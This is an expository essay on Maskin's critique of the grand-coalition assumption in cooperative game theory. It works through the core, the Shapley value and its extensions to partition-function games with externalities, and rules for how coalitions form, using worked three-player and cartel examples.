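# Maskin's critique of the grand-coalition assumption and the problem of modelling several coalitions

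## Coalitions, their worth and the assumption that everyone joins, 1944 to 1974

Cooperative game theory studies players who can sign binding agreements, and most of it assumes that all the players join a single agreement. In *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics?* (2016), the economist Eric Maskin objected that this assumption fails when a group's payoff depends on what other groups do. He called developing a theory of several coexisting groups perhaps the most important open problem in the field.

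An agreement is binding when someone outside it will enforce it. In *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*, Chan (2024) contrasts contracts, which the state enforces, with the credible threats that players must rely on when they have no contract. Two firms that sign a joint venture can take each other to court. If they only have an understanding that neither will cut its price, nothing but the fear of a price war holds them to it. This second situation belongs to noncooperative game theory, the half of the subject that economists use more.

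A coalition is a set of players who have signed a binding agreement with one another. A single player also counts as a coalition, and the coalition of all players is the grand coalition. A coalition structure, or partition, divides all the players into coalitions that do not overlap. With three players, for example, players 2 and 3 could form one coalition and player 1 another.

### Worth, and a game with three players

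When players can make binding agreements, a theorist can write down one number for each coalition instead of listing every strategy. This number, the coalition's worth, is the total that its members can get on their own whatever the other players do. The rule that assigns each coalition its worth is called the characteristic function, usually written v. Many different games of strategy lead to the same characteristic function. Maskin counts this as an advantage because small changes in the available strategies can overturn a noncooperative prediction.

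A single number can describe a coalition's worth only if the members can divide that worth among themselves in any way they like, as they can with money. This assumption is called transferable utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern openly adopted it as a simplification in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that founded game theory. They assumed that everyone in the economy pursues money, and that money is divisible, freely transferable and identical with whatever satisfaction each person wants.

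Let v(S) be the amount that a coalition S can earn. In a game with three players, each player earns 0 alone. The pairs can earn v({1,2}) = 12, v({1,3}) = 13 and v({2,3}) = 14, and all three players together can earn v({1,2,3}) = 24. Maskin's example uses these numbers and adds a payoff for the player outside a pair, who gets nothing here.

The game is superadditive, which means that any two coalitions S and T with no member in common get at least as much merged as they get in total apart, or v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T). For instance, when player 1 joins the pair {2,3}, the total rises from 14 + 0 to 24. An outcome is efficient when all players' payoffs add up to the largest possible total, which is 24 here.

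### The core and the Shapley value

One approach to dividing 24 among three players is to look for the core, the set of divisions that no group can better by leaving. Players 1 and 2 can earn 12 on their own, players 1 and 3 can earn 13, and players 2 and 3 can earn 14. A division (x₁, x₂, x₃) of the 24 is therefore in the core when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 12, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 13 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 14. The equal split is in the core because it gives every pair 16. Since the total is fixed, the conditions limit player 1 to at most 10, player 2 to at most 11 and player 3 to at most 12. Many divisions meet these conditions, including (10, 11, 3) and (1, 11, 12).

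Other games have no core. In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley worked out exactly when a core exists, and Manea (2017), in *Cooperative Games*, explains their condition in terms of time. Suppose each player has one day and may split it among several coalitions, which produce in proportion to the time their members put in. If the three players spend half a day in each pair, they produce 6 + 6.5 + 7 = 19.5. The core is non-empty if no such timetable produces more than the grand coalition, which here produces 24.

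Superadditivity alone does not guarantee a nonempty core. Ray shows this in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* with a game in which each pair is worth a and all three players together are worth b. The game is superadditive whenever b exceeds a, but its core is empty unless b is at least one and a half times a. In the running example, if the grand coalition were worth 18 instead of 24, it would still earn more than any pair, but no division of the 18 would satisfy all three pairs at once.

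The Shapley value takes another route and picks a single division in every game. Its inventor wanted a way to put a number on the prospect of having to play a game, as Shapley explains in *A Value for n-person Games* (1953). For player i in a game with n players the formula is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain player i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what player i adds to S by joining it. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S are already present when player i arrives, if the players arrive one by one and every order is equally likely. Each player therefore gets an average of what he adds on arrival. With three players there are six orders:

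| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 11 | 13 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Average | 7.5 | 8 | 8.5 |

The Shapley value is thus (7.5, 8, 8.5). It lies in the core, since the pairs receive 15.5, 16 and 16.5. Player 3, who belongs to the two most productive pairs, receives the most.

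The arrival story is only a way of computing the average and does not describe how the players reach agreement. In every row of the table, all three players end up together. If the grand coalition is worth 18 instead of 24, the formula gives (5.5, 6, 6.5). Players 2 and 3 then receive 12.5 between them, although they could get 14 by leaving together. The other two pairs would also gain by leaving, but the formula still divides the grand coalition's worth among all three players.

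### Where the numbers come from

Somebody has to supply the 12, 13 and 14, and von Neumann and Morgenstern had a procedure for deriving them from an underlying game of strategy. Pick a coalition S. Let everyone outside it act together as one opponent, so that only two sides remain. For each joint plan that S might adopt, find the lowest total payoff to which the opponents could hold it. The worth of S is the highest of these lowest payoffs, the amount that S can guarantee itself against the most hostile conduct possible:

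v(S) = max (over the joint strategies of S) min (over the joint strategies of the others) of the total payoff to S.

This is a sensible measure in a zero-sum game, where the payoffs of all players add up to zero. Whatever S wins, its opponents lose, so opponents who care only about their own payoffs will hold S to as little as they can. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that, when both sides may randomise, the most that one side can guarantee itself equals the least to which the other can hold it, as Forgó (2004) recounts in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*. The worth of a coalition in a zero-sum game is therefore both the amount it can guarantee itself and a reasonable forecast of what it will get.

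Few economic situations are zero-sum. Ray illustrates the trouble this causes with two firms that sell the same good and each choose how much to produce. For example, suppose the price is 12 minus total output, with a floor of zero, and production costs nothing. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's, each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If they sign an agreement to act as a monopoly, they produce 6 units in total and earn 36. The procedure of 1944 assigns a firm acting alone a worth of zero, because its rival could flood the market with 12 units and drive the price to zero. By that measure, a contract that gives one firm 35 and the other 1 is in the core. Yet the second firm can break off the talks and expect 16, since a rival that flooded the market would also earn nothing.

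In a passage that Ray quotes, von Neumann and Morgenstern grant that outside zero-sum games a coalition naturally wants to raise its own payoff, which is a different aim from hurting its opponent. They defended their approach by arguing that a coalition can use its power to inflict losses as pressure to extract compensation, and that the real justification would lie in "success in examples". To treat these games formally, they added a fictitious player who absorbs whatever the real players jointly gain or lose, which makes the enlarged game zero-sum. Chan notes that the fictitious player has no influence over how the others play, though he can compensate them for cooperating, and the resulting characteristic functions found little use.

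Two properties of the procedure had lasting consequences. First, it makes every game superadditive. If S and T each have a plan that guarantees a certain amount whatever outsiders do, the merged coalition can carry out both plans and secure at least the sum. Second, it assigns each coalition a single number, calculated as if all outsiders had united against it, so the model omits from the start how outsiders actually organise themselves.

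### How everyone comes to join

With superadditivity in hand, the grand coalition is a few lines away.

1. Start from any coalition structure, made up of coalitions B₁, B₂ and so on up to Bₚ. The players together earn v(B₁) + v(B₂) + … + v(Bₚ).
2. Merge B₁ with B₂. Superadditivity implies that the merged coalition earns at least what the two earned apart, and the remaining coalitions earn what they earned before, because their worth does not depend on anyone else. The total has not fallen. Repeat until one coalition is left, and it follows that v(N), the worth of the grand coalition N, is at least as large as the original total.
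3. Since utility is transferable, the grand coalition can pay every player what he had before and share out whatever remains.
4. Now suppose that the outcome is efficient. The payoffs then add up to v(N), and if every other structure earns strictly less, only the grand coalition can pay them.

In the running example the five possible structures earn 0, 12, 13, 14 and 24. Efficiency leaves one candidate.

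The first three steps are arithmetic, but the conclusion depends on step 4, which is a premise about how bargaining ends. The premise has some merit, because people who can see that talking a little longer would gain them another 10 have a reason to continue. But a characteristic function doesn't include offers, refusals or the order in which people speak. The theory assumes that the grand coalition forms, and most of the standard solutions include this assumption in their definitions, since both the core and the Shapley value consist of payoffs that add up to v(N). Manea acknowledges this to students, and warns that the solutions are attractive only for games in which the grand coalition can do at least as well for every player as any other arrangement. As Forgó observes, this mostly left the theory with the question of how to divide v(N).

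A non-empty core shows that the grand coalition can survive once it exists. If the core is empty, some group will always want to leave, but this does not show which coalitions would replace the grand coalition.

Smaller coalitions also have a place in the book of 1944. Its solution is the stable set, a set of divisions in which none overturns another and which together overturn every division outside the set. One division overturns another if the members of some coalition all prefer it and can secure their shares by themselves. Suppose three players have 1 to divide and any two of them can control it. One stable set consists of the three divisions in which two players take a half each and the third gets nothing. The division (½, ½, 0) strongly suggests a coalition of the first two players. Lucas and Maceli (1977), in *Discrete Partition Function Games*, point out that for three players one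 can usually infer a coalition structure from the payoffs in this way. In this example, though, any pair can earn the full amount, so a two-player coalition loses no efficiency and the payoffs still add up to v(N).

### Letting worth depend on the other coalitions

In *N-person games in partition function form* (1963), Thrall and Lucas replaced the characteristic function with a partition function, which gives each coalition a worth that may depend on the coalition structure. The characteristic function is the special case in which the worth does not depend on the structure. Thrall and Lucas worked out their theory in full for games with up to three players.

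With three players, a characteristic function has seven numbers, one for each coalition. There are five coalition structures: everyone apart, everyone together, and three in which a pair faces a single player. A partition function has ten numbers, because each player on his own has two, one for when the other two are apart and one for when they have merged.

The gap between those two numbers is an externality, the effect that other players have on a coalition's worth when they merge or split. It is positive if their merging helps the coalition. For example, if two of three villages that fish the same lake agree to catch less, the third catches more. It is negative if their merging harms the coalition. When two of three countries abolish the tariffs between them, for instance, their importers may stop buying from the third.

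The second step of the argument above fails when there are externalities. It assumed that the remaining coalitions earn what they earned before, but with a partition function each merger can raise or lower the other coalitions' worth. Chan explains that computing worth separately for each coalition structure would not rescue the old hostile-opponent calculation, because the amount a coalition can guarantee itself whatever the others do is by construction the same however they are grouped.

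Theorists were slow to adopt the new form. They began to extend the Shapley value to it in 1977. That year, Lucas and Maceli counted several dozen reformulations of the 1944 model, none satisfactory for every application. They conceded that the classical theories do not show the bargaining in which coalition structures form and dissolve, but thought that critics often overstated this objection. They also thought that people had learned more about society from the old static models than from the newer, more abstract ones.

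### Coalition structures as given

In *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (1974), Robert Aumann and Jacques Dreze kept the characteristic function but took a coalition structure as given, and asked how the members of each coalition would divide what it earns. No money passes between coalitions, so the payoffs inside each one add up to its own worth. Players may still point to possible partners in other coalitions when they bargain.

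How much such outside opportunities matter depends on the solution. Aumann and Dreze proved that they don't affect the Shapley value once it respects the coalition structure, so each coalition divides its worth as if no other players existed. If players 2 and 3 of the running example form a coalition and player 1 stays outside, they get 7 each, even though players 1 and 3 could earn 13 together and players 1 and 2 only 12. The core does depend on outside opportunities, and it is empty unless the structure earns as much in total as any other could. The structure with {2,3} together and player 1 alone earns 14 when 24 was possible, so its core is empty.

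None of this explains why a particular structure should arise, as Aumann and Dreze acknowledged. They pictured players who go to business lunches in separate groups and negotiate on the understanding that those groups will form. The model does not explain how the lunch groups are chosen. They called the work a contribution to partial equilibrium analysis, which studies one part of a problem while holding the rest fixed.

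They did, however, discuss at length why the groups might not include everyone. They began by rejecting the usual explanations for separate coalitions, which were poor communication, antitrust law and personal ties. The first two fail because a coalition that cannot form cannot be used as a threat either. If the law forbids a coalition, for example, a theorist cannot consistently exclude it from the structure and still count it as an opportunity. Such obstacles belong in the characteristic function, and once they are included, the game may no longer be superadditive.

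That is their simplest case. Acting together may be "difficult, costly, or illegal", and payments between players may be restricted or carry transaction costs. Sharing can also change how people behave. Two farmers who merge their farms and split the proceeds may each work with less care, and the joint harvest may fall short of what they grew separately, even if they gain from dividing the labour. In the running example, suppose administering a three-way agreement uses up 11 of the 24. The grand coalition is then worth 13, while players 2 and 3 can earn 14 by themselves, so the main incentive for everyone to join is gone.

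They had two further arguments about superadditive games. One concerns motives that the players keep out of the bargaining. In their example, academics remain divided among countries, although the United States could probably hire every professor in a small country such as Israel at a considerably higher salary. The professors stay because they prefer to live at home. This preference is left out of the coalitions' worth partly because it is hard to measure and hard to prove to colleagues. Including it would also mean that the people most attached to their country earned the least, since they could not credibly threaten to leave, and everyone might agree that salaries should not work like that. The argument is plausible, but it places the cause of separate coalitions outside the theory.

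The other argument, which Aumann and Dreze credit to Michael Maschler, uses only the characteristic function. Three players earn 0 alone, 8 in any pair and 9 all together. Players 1 and 2 happen to be at lunch without player 3. They can sign an agreement at once and take 4 each. If they invite player 3, each of the three will probably get 3. They could offer him only ½ and keep 4¼ each, but once he joins them he can bargain with either one separately, and the outcome becomes unpredictable. So they sign without him, and the three players together earn 8 instead of 9. Aumann and Dreze add that players who understand this will look for chances to make a deal in pairs, without the third player.

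This is a real case of separate coalitions without externalities, but it depends on particular conditions. The third player adds little, and the core is empty because the pairs' worths sum to 24, while a nonempty core requires a sum of at most 18, twice the grand coalition's worth of 9. The case also depends on the order of events. If players 1 and 2 could sign for their 8 first and then bargain as a unit with player 3 over the remaining 1, they would lose nothing by inviting him.

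In the game where the pairs are worth 12, 13 and 14 and all three players together are worth 24, nobody has a reason to stop at a pair. Players 2 and 3 would get 7 each from an even split of their 14, compared with 8 and 8.5 from the Shapley value of the whole game, and the other pairs would do worse. Maskin's version changes only one number. It gives 9 to a player who stays outside a pair, which is more than the Shapley value gives any of the three players in the first game.

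## Dividing the total when coalitions affect one another, from 1977

In Maskin's version of the running example, a player outside a pair gets 9, so the Shapley formula no longer applies as it stands. The formula requires a single number for what player 1 can get alone, but player 1 now gets 0 if the other two stay apart and 9 if they form a pair.

From 1977 on, theorists proposed formulas that work with partition functions. Maskin was referring to this work when he said that even the theories with externalities take the grand coalition for granted, and he was right. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017), in *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities*, note that every value in their survey of the axiomatic work divides the worth of the grand coalition, on the assumption that it will form. In a comment on Maskin, de Clippel and Serrano (2008), in *Bargaining,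 Coalitions and Externalities*, say that most if not all existing work requires a value to be efficient. They also ask why anyone would design a value that leaves some of the profit undistributed.

### Myerson's extension

In this literature, an axiom is a condition that a formula must meet in every game. The Shapley value is the only formula that meets the following four axioms. The payoffs add up to v(N) (efficiency). They do not depend on the players' names (symmetry). When a theorist adds two games together, number by number, each player's payoff in the combined game is the sum of that player's payoffs in the two games (additivity). A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

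Myerson (1977), in *Values of games in partition function form*, adapted these axioms to games with externalities. He covered both efficiency and the players who add nothing with a single condition, the carrier axiom. Take a group of players S, and any coalition T in any coalition structure Q. Strike out the members of T who are not in S, and split every coalition in Q along the line between S and everyone else. If this never changes the coalition's worth, S is a carrier. In symbols,

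v(T, Q) = v(T ∩ S, Q ∧ {S, N∖S}),

where the last term is the structure Q after the split. The axiom gives the whole of v(N) to the members of a carrier.

The set of all players is always a carrier because it leaves nobody out. For that set, the axiom means that everyone's payoffs add up to v(N). Efficiency is therefore a starting assumption about how much there is to divide, and the derivation includes no check on whether the players would agree to join.

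The carrier axiom, symmetry and additivity together leave exactly one formula, but its results can look odd. Macho-Stadler and colleagues discuss a game in which three players earn 1 if they all form one coalition, and player 1 also earns 1 alone if players 2 and 3 form a coalition. Everything else is worth 0. Player 1 is a carrier, so Myerson's value gives him everything, even though players 2 and 3 control whether he earns anything on his own. If player 1 instead earns 1 alone only when players 2 and 3 stay apart, Myerson's value gives him nothing and the other two a half each.

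### Where a player goes after leaving

A player's contribution to a coalition is the amount it would lose if he left. With externalities, that loss depends on where he goes. In Maskin's game, suppose player 2 leaves the pair {1,2}, which earns 12. If he stays alone, player 1 gets 0, so the loss is 12. If he joins player 3, player 1 free-rides on the new pair and gets 9, so the loss is 3.

Any extension of the Shapley value has to specify which of these numbers counts, and Shapley's original axioms do not determine the choice. Oskar Skibski proved in a doctoral thesis that each way of weighting the possible destinations leads to its own unique value. Every value that satisfies a direct translation of Shapley's axioms arises in this way.

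De Clippel and Serrano (2007), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, split the loss into two parts. Player 1 loses 12 when player 2 leaves, and regains 9 when player 2 joins player 3. De Clippel and Serrano call the 12 player 2's intrinsic marginal contribution and treat the 9 as an externality. If a player's payoff may depend only on his intrinsic contributions, only one formula is efficient and symmetric. They call it the externality-free value, and Pham Do and Norde had also proposed it. It applies the Shapley value to what each coalition earns when all outsiders are on their own.

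In Maskin's game, this method sets the worth of a single player at 0, so the payoffs are 7.5, 8 and 8.5, as in the game without externalities. Player 1's free-rider payoff of 9 is not part of anything that players 2 or 3 contribute, so their payoffs can't depend on it. Since the three payoffs must add up to 24, player 1's payoff can't depend on it either. A theorist who assumes that all three players share the 24 therefore removes the one number that might persuade player 1 to stay out.

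De Clippel and Serrano use the externality-free value as a benchmark and ask how far externalities could justify departing from it. They require that a player's payoff never fall when his contributions to coalitions rise, wherever he might go after leaving them. This condition limits each player's payoff to a range around the benchmark.

Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein took a different approach in 2007. They credit each coalition with an average of its worth over all the ways in which outsiders might organise themselves, and then apply the Shapley value. The weight on a particular arrangement of the outsiders is

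∏ (|T| − 1)! / (n − |S|)!,

where the product runs over the outside coalitions T, and n − |S| is the number of outsiders. Two outsiders are together or apart with weight ½ each. With three outsiders, the weights are ⅓ for all together, ⅙ for all apart and ⅙ for each of the three ways to have a pair and a single player.

These weights follow from an axiom about similar games. In both of the games for which Myerson's value differed so much, player 1 can earn 1 alone, but the first game requires the other two players to be together and the second requires them to be apart. The axiom requires that players 2 and 3 each get the same amount in one game as in the other. The averaged value gives ½ to player 1 and ¼ to each of the others in both games.

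In 2009, McQuillin proposed a value at the opposite extreme from the externality-free value. It credits each coalition with what it earns when all outsiders form a single coalition against it. One of his axioms requires that applying the value again, to the payoffs it has produced, changes nothing. According to Macho-Stadler and colleagues, he said the result could mean either that most of the information in a partition function is irrelevant to fair shares, or that no value can use all of it and still satisfy his axioms.

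### One free-rider

These proposals all give 7.5, 8 and 8.5 in Maskin's game, so the game cannot distinguish between them. De Clippel and Serrano explain why by splitting the game into two parts. The first leaves out the extra 1 that the pair {1,3} earns over 12 and the extra 2 that the pair {2,3} earns. It treats the players identically, so each gets 8. The second contains only those extras and has no externalities, and its Shapley value is (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The externality is the same for everyone, so no player can use it to claim more than the others.

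Their Example 5 makes it lopsided. Only player 1 can now free-ride. He gets 9 when players 2 and 3 form a pair, while players 2 and 3 get 0 when they are the one left out. All other numbers stay the same. The only open question is what to enter as player 1's worth alone, and α measures the weight on the case in which players 2 and 3 are together. His worth alone becomes

α × 9 + (1 − α) × 0 = 9α.

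Player 1 arrives first in a third of the orders and now adds 9α there instead of 0, so his average rises from 7.5 to 7.5 + 3α. Players 2 and 3 each add 9α less in the one order in which they arrive directly after player 1, which costs them 1.5α on average. The payoffs are therefore

(7.5 + 3α, 8 − 1.5α, 8.5 − 1.5α).

| Division of the 24 | α | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
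| Externality-free value | 0 | 7.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Averaged value | ½ | 9 | 7.25 | 7.75 |
| McQuillin's value | 1 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Myerson's value | 2 | 13.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

The endpoints α = 0 and α = 1 are also the limits of the range that de Clippel and Serrano allow. Myerson's value falls well outside that range. With three players, his formula is equivalent to doubling a player's worth when the other two form a coalition, then subtracting that player's worth when all three are apart.

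These differences matter because players 2 and 3 could sign an agreement without player 1. If they split their 14 evenly, the payoffs would be 9, 7 and 7. At α = 0 player 1 would prefer that, since the grand coalition gives him only 7.5. At α = 1 player 2 would prefer it, since he gets 6.5 in the grand coalition, and player 3 would be indifferent. De Clippel and Serrano point out that all three do strictly better in the grand coalition only when α lies between ½ and ⅔. The averaged value falls just outside this range because it gives player 1 exactly 9, the same as he would get if players 2 and 3 signed without him.

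The averaged value also has awkward cases. De Clippel and Serrano construct a game in which 101 players earn 1 all together, and player 1 also earns 1 by himself if the other hundred all stay apart. That arrangement has a weight of 1 divided by 100 factorial, so the averaged value is almost exactly equal for everyone. The externality-free value gives player 1 about twice as much as anyone else. De Clippel and Serrano find the nearly equal split counterintuitive in such an asymmetric game. That seems right if the others would stay apart, but a hundred people who are free to join up may well do so.

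### The case for averaging, 2025

Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, argue for the averaged value from a different principle of fairness. Myerson showed in 1980 that, without externalities, efficiency and balanced contributions together single out the Shapley value. Balanced contributions means that player 1 loses as much when player 2 leaves as player 2 loses when player 1 leaves.

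To use this with externalities, one has to decide what game remains when a player drops out. Casajus and colleagues assume that the missing player is equally likely to have stayed alone or to have attached himself to any one of the outsiders. Take player 2 out of Maskin's game. Player 1, on his own, then faces player 3, who may or may not have player 2 with him. Player 1's worth is the average of 0 and 9, which is 4.5, and the same holds for player 3. Together they earn 13, so they get 6.5 each. In the same way, players 1 and 2 get 6 each without player 3, and players 2 and 3 get 7 each without player 1. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the payoffs in the full game, balanced contributions and efficiency require

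x₁ − 6.5 = x₂ − 7,
x₁ − 6 = x₃ − 7,
x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 24.

The solution is again 7.5, 8 and 8.5. In Example 5 the same steps give 9, 7.25 and 7.75. Casajus and colleagues prove that the averaged value is the only one that satisfies both conditions in every game.

This is a good argument for people who find balanced contributions a more convincing standard of fairness than additivity, which is mainly a mathematical convenience. But the result depends on the rule for removing a player. De Clippel and Serrano had already noted that if a player who leaves always stays alone, balanced contributions lead to the externality-free value instead. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner had defended their removal rule in *Random partitions, potential of the Shapley value* (2024) because it preserves further properties of the Shapley value. People still disagree about where a leaver goes, but the disagreement is now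 about which removal rule to use. Efficiency remains an axiom throughout.

### When the grand coalition is not the best

The efficiency axiom requires the players to divide v(N), whether or not that is the largest total available. Hafalir (2007) showed in *Efficiency in coalition games with externalities* that superadditivity does not guarantee that the grand coalition is efficient when coalitions affect one another.

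Maskin's version of superadditivity requires any two coalitions to earn at least as much after merging as before, while all the others stay as they are. Suppose that three firms earn 4 each when separate. If two of them merge, they earn 8 and take all the third firm's business, so it earns 0. If all three merge, they earn 9. No merger of two coalitions reduces their combined earnings, since 8 equals 4 + 4 and 9 exceeds 8 + 0. Yet the three firms earn 12 when separate and only 9 together. The total can fall because the first merger takes away the third firm's earnings, and superadditivity does not limit losses to firms outside a merger.

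Hafalir's remedy is a condition modelled on convexity, which in a game without externalities means that a player adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a smaller one inside it. Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues (2021), in *On Convexity in Cooperative Games with Externalities*, state it in full:

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

The players outside both S and T keep the same arrangement throughout. When S forms, the members of T who are not in S make up one coalition. When T forms, the members of S who are not in T do the same. When the intersection forms, these two groups are separate coalitions. With S = {1,2} and T = {2,3}, the condition in the example is v(N) + 4 ≥ 8 + 8, so the grand coalition would have to earn at least 12, which is exactly what the firms earn apart.

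The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the grand coalition to be efficient. Maskin's game fails it, because 24 + 0 is less than 12 + 14, yet the grand coalition is efficient there, since it earns 24 and the other structures earn 0, 21, 22 and 23 in total. Hafalir's objection is therefore different from Maskin's, because it concerns games with negative externalities in which the players may be better off without a grand coalition. In Maskin's game the externality is positive and the players would produce the most if everyone joined, but each has a reason to let the others join without them.

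One can also require efficiency without assuming that the grand coalition forms. For games without externalities, Béal, Casajus and colleagues (2019), in *Cohesive efficiency in TU-games*, let the players share the largest total that any coalition structure can produce. If that structure has several coalitions, however, the sharing may require payments between them, and so some agreement that covers everyone.

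### Fair shares and the decision to join

The best defence of all these values is that they are rules for dividing a total fairly, and such rules need not predict who will join, which is Maskin's question. De Clippel and Serrano (2005), in an earlier version of *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, allow two readings of the efficiency axiom. Either the game is superadditive and the theorist requires an efficient outcome, or the grand coalition has to form for some outside reason and the only task left is to divide its worth.

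The defence succeeds on the second reading. For example, if a court has ordered three companies to clean up a lake together, an arbitrator can divide the savings without a theory of why they cooperate. What each company could have gained under other arrangements is still relevant, because it affects what that company can fairly claim.

The first reading doesn't answer Maskin's objection, since requiring an efficient outcome doesn't give anyone a reason to accept it. Some theorists have tried to supply the reason by designing bargaining games that end in these divisions. In Ju and Wettstein (2025), *Bidding with Coalitional Externalities*, the players bid for the right to propose a division of v(N). If anyone refuses the proposal, the others bargain among themselves while the proposer waits. The grand coalition forms, and the outcome is either the externality-free value or McQuillin's, depending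 on what rejected proposers may do next. Suitable rules can therefore lead everyone to join a single coalition. But de Clippel and Serrano, who also study a model in which players first choose whom to bargain with, caution that such results depend strongly on the procedure. Other procedures lead to inefficient outcomes only when there are externalities.

When joining is voluntary, it is hard to separate whether a rule is fair from whether players will join. In Example 5, a mediator could choose an α that makes everyone willing to join. In Maskin's game, the choice of α can't affect participation, because every α gives the same payoffs, all below 9. Player 2, for example, gets 8 under the rule. If he leaves, he will get 9 if players 1 and 3 stay together and nothing if they split up.

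## What a group that leaves expects from the others, from 1983

Player 2 cannot tell whether leaving would benefit him until he has some view of what players 1 and 3 will do next. Similarly, when coalitions affect one another, the core depends on what a group that leaves expects from the others. In Maskin's game, the same partition function can therefore give different cores. If everyone expects the two players left behind to stay together, a lone leaver expects to get 9, so all three players demand at least 9. Their demands total at least 27, but the grand coalition has only 24 to share, so the core is empty. If everyone expects the other two to split up, a lone leaver expects nothing, so only the pairs' values of 12, 13 and 14 matter, and the core is as large as in the game without externalities.

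A group that considers leaving has to predict how the players outside it will organise themselves. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, call this the prediction problem. For a long time theorists dealt with it by assuming an answer.

### Four rules for the reaction

The oldest answer is that the group expects the worst from the others. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used this assumption to compute a coalition's worth, and around 1960 Robert Aumann extended it to games that are not zero-sum. Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, compared several answers. They first valued each player's position in every coalition structure, then asked which structures are stable once players can regroup. Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, explains that they needed more than one notion of stability because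 a departing coalition's payoff depends on how outsiders react.

Abe (2019), in *Stable Coalition Structures*, restates their four rules in a form that is easy to apply. A group breaks up the existing structure in the following cases:

- **α:** The group can arrange itself in one way that benefits all its members however the outsiders arrange themselves.
- **β:** However the outsiders arrange themselves, the group can find an arrangement that benefits all its members.
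- **γ:** All its members gain if the coalitions they have left fall apart into single players.
- **δ:** All its members gain if the players they have left behind in each coalition stay together.

(This α is unrelated to the weight α in the formulas for dividing 24.) Under γ and δ, coalitions that lose no members stay as they are. Suppose eight players form the coalitions {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8}, and players 3 and 4 leave to form a pair. Under γ, players 1, 2, 5 and 6 all end up alone. Under δ, players 1 and 2 stay together, as do players 5 and 6.

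Hart and Kurz derived γ and δ from two games in which each player names the coalition he wants to join. In the γ game, a coalition forms only if everyone in it has named it. In the δ game, all players who name the same coalition end up together, even if another member of that coalition named a different one. If players 1 and 2 both name {1,2,3} but player 3 names {2,3}, all three end up alone in the γ game, while players 1 and 2 end up together in the δ game. So γ suits a contract that lapses when any signatory withdraws, and δ suits one that continues among the rest.

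A group that leaves the grand coalition expects all the others to act as single players under γ, and to remain one coalition under δ. When externalities are positive, the group does better if the others stay together, so leaving is more attractive under δ. When they are negative, leaving is more attractive under γ. Abe proves that with positive externalities every structure that is stable under δ is also stable under γ, and that with negative externalities the reverse holds.

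Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens used the break-up expectation in a theory of pollution treaties in 1997. In their model, a group of countries that rejects a worldwide treaty expects every other country to act alone in its own interest. The γ-core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on for itself, given this expectation. Cleaner air is a positive externality, so this expectation makes leaving unattractive and helps hold the treaty together.

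The obvious objection is that the countries left behind may not want to break up. If player 2 leaves in Maskin's game, players 1 and 3 can earn 13 together and nothing apart. They seem to have no reason to give up 13 to punish a player who has already left.

Chander (2015), in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, offers a reason. He lets players look several moves ahead and allows coalitions to split and merge again. Suppose the three players get 8 each in the grand coalition and player 2 leaves. Players 1 and 3 now share 13, so at least one of them gets no more than 6.5. That player can leave too, which puts all three on their own with nothing. Everyone then gains by signing again for 8 each, so player 2 ends up where he began. The equal split satisfies Chander's conditions for a stable outcome in Maskin's game.

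This answers the objection only if players care about their final payoff and ignore what they earn before then, as Chander assumes. Someone has to give up a guaranteed 6.5 in the hope that two others will then sign. If the talks might take long or fail, the two players could easily prefer to keep their 13.

### A cartel of three firms

Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, use a small market to show how much depends on the expected reaction. Three firms sell the same good, and each chooses how much to produce. The price is A − bx, where x is total output, and each unit costs c to make. If m sellers decide independently, each earns

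K / (m + 1)², where K = (A − c)² / b.

Firms that have signed an agreement count as one seller. K is 144 in the market from the first section, where the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing.

| Coalition structure | Each coalition earns | Each firm earns, if partners share equally | With K = 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | K/4 | K/12 | 12 |
| One firm against a pair | K/9 | K/9 alone, K/18 in the pair | 16 alone, 8 in the pair |
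| All three apart | K/16 | K/16 | 9 |

The full cartel earns K/4. However the firms divide this, at least one of them gets no more than K/12. Whether that firm should leave depends on the rule:

- If it fears the worst, it expects 0, as a lone firm did under the procedure of 1944, and would accept any share at all. Ray and Vohra call this "clearly absurd".
- If it expects the other two to stay together, it expects K/9 and leaves.
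- If it expects them to break up, it expects K/16, which is less than K/12, and an equal share keeps it in.

Ray and Vohra choose between these answers by looking at the two firms left behind. Together they earn K/9, so one of them gets at most K/18. If that firm left its partner, the market would have three independent sellers and the firm would earn K/16. This is more than K/18, so the pair breaks up. The firm that left first can foresee this, so it compares its share of the cartel with K/16, not K/9. The cartel therefore survives under any division of K/4 that gives every firm at least K/16. With K = 144, each firm must get at least 9 of the 36.

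The break-up expectation is right here, but for a reason specific to this market. When a pair restricts its output, the price rises and the outsider takes advantage by producing more. The pair bears the whole cost of the restraint, so each partner is better off competing.

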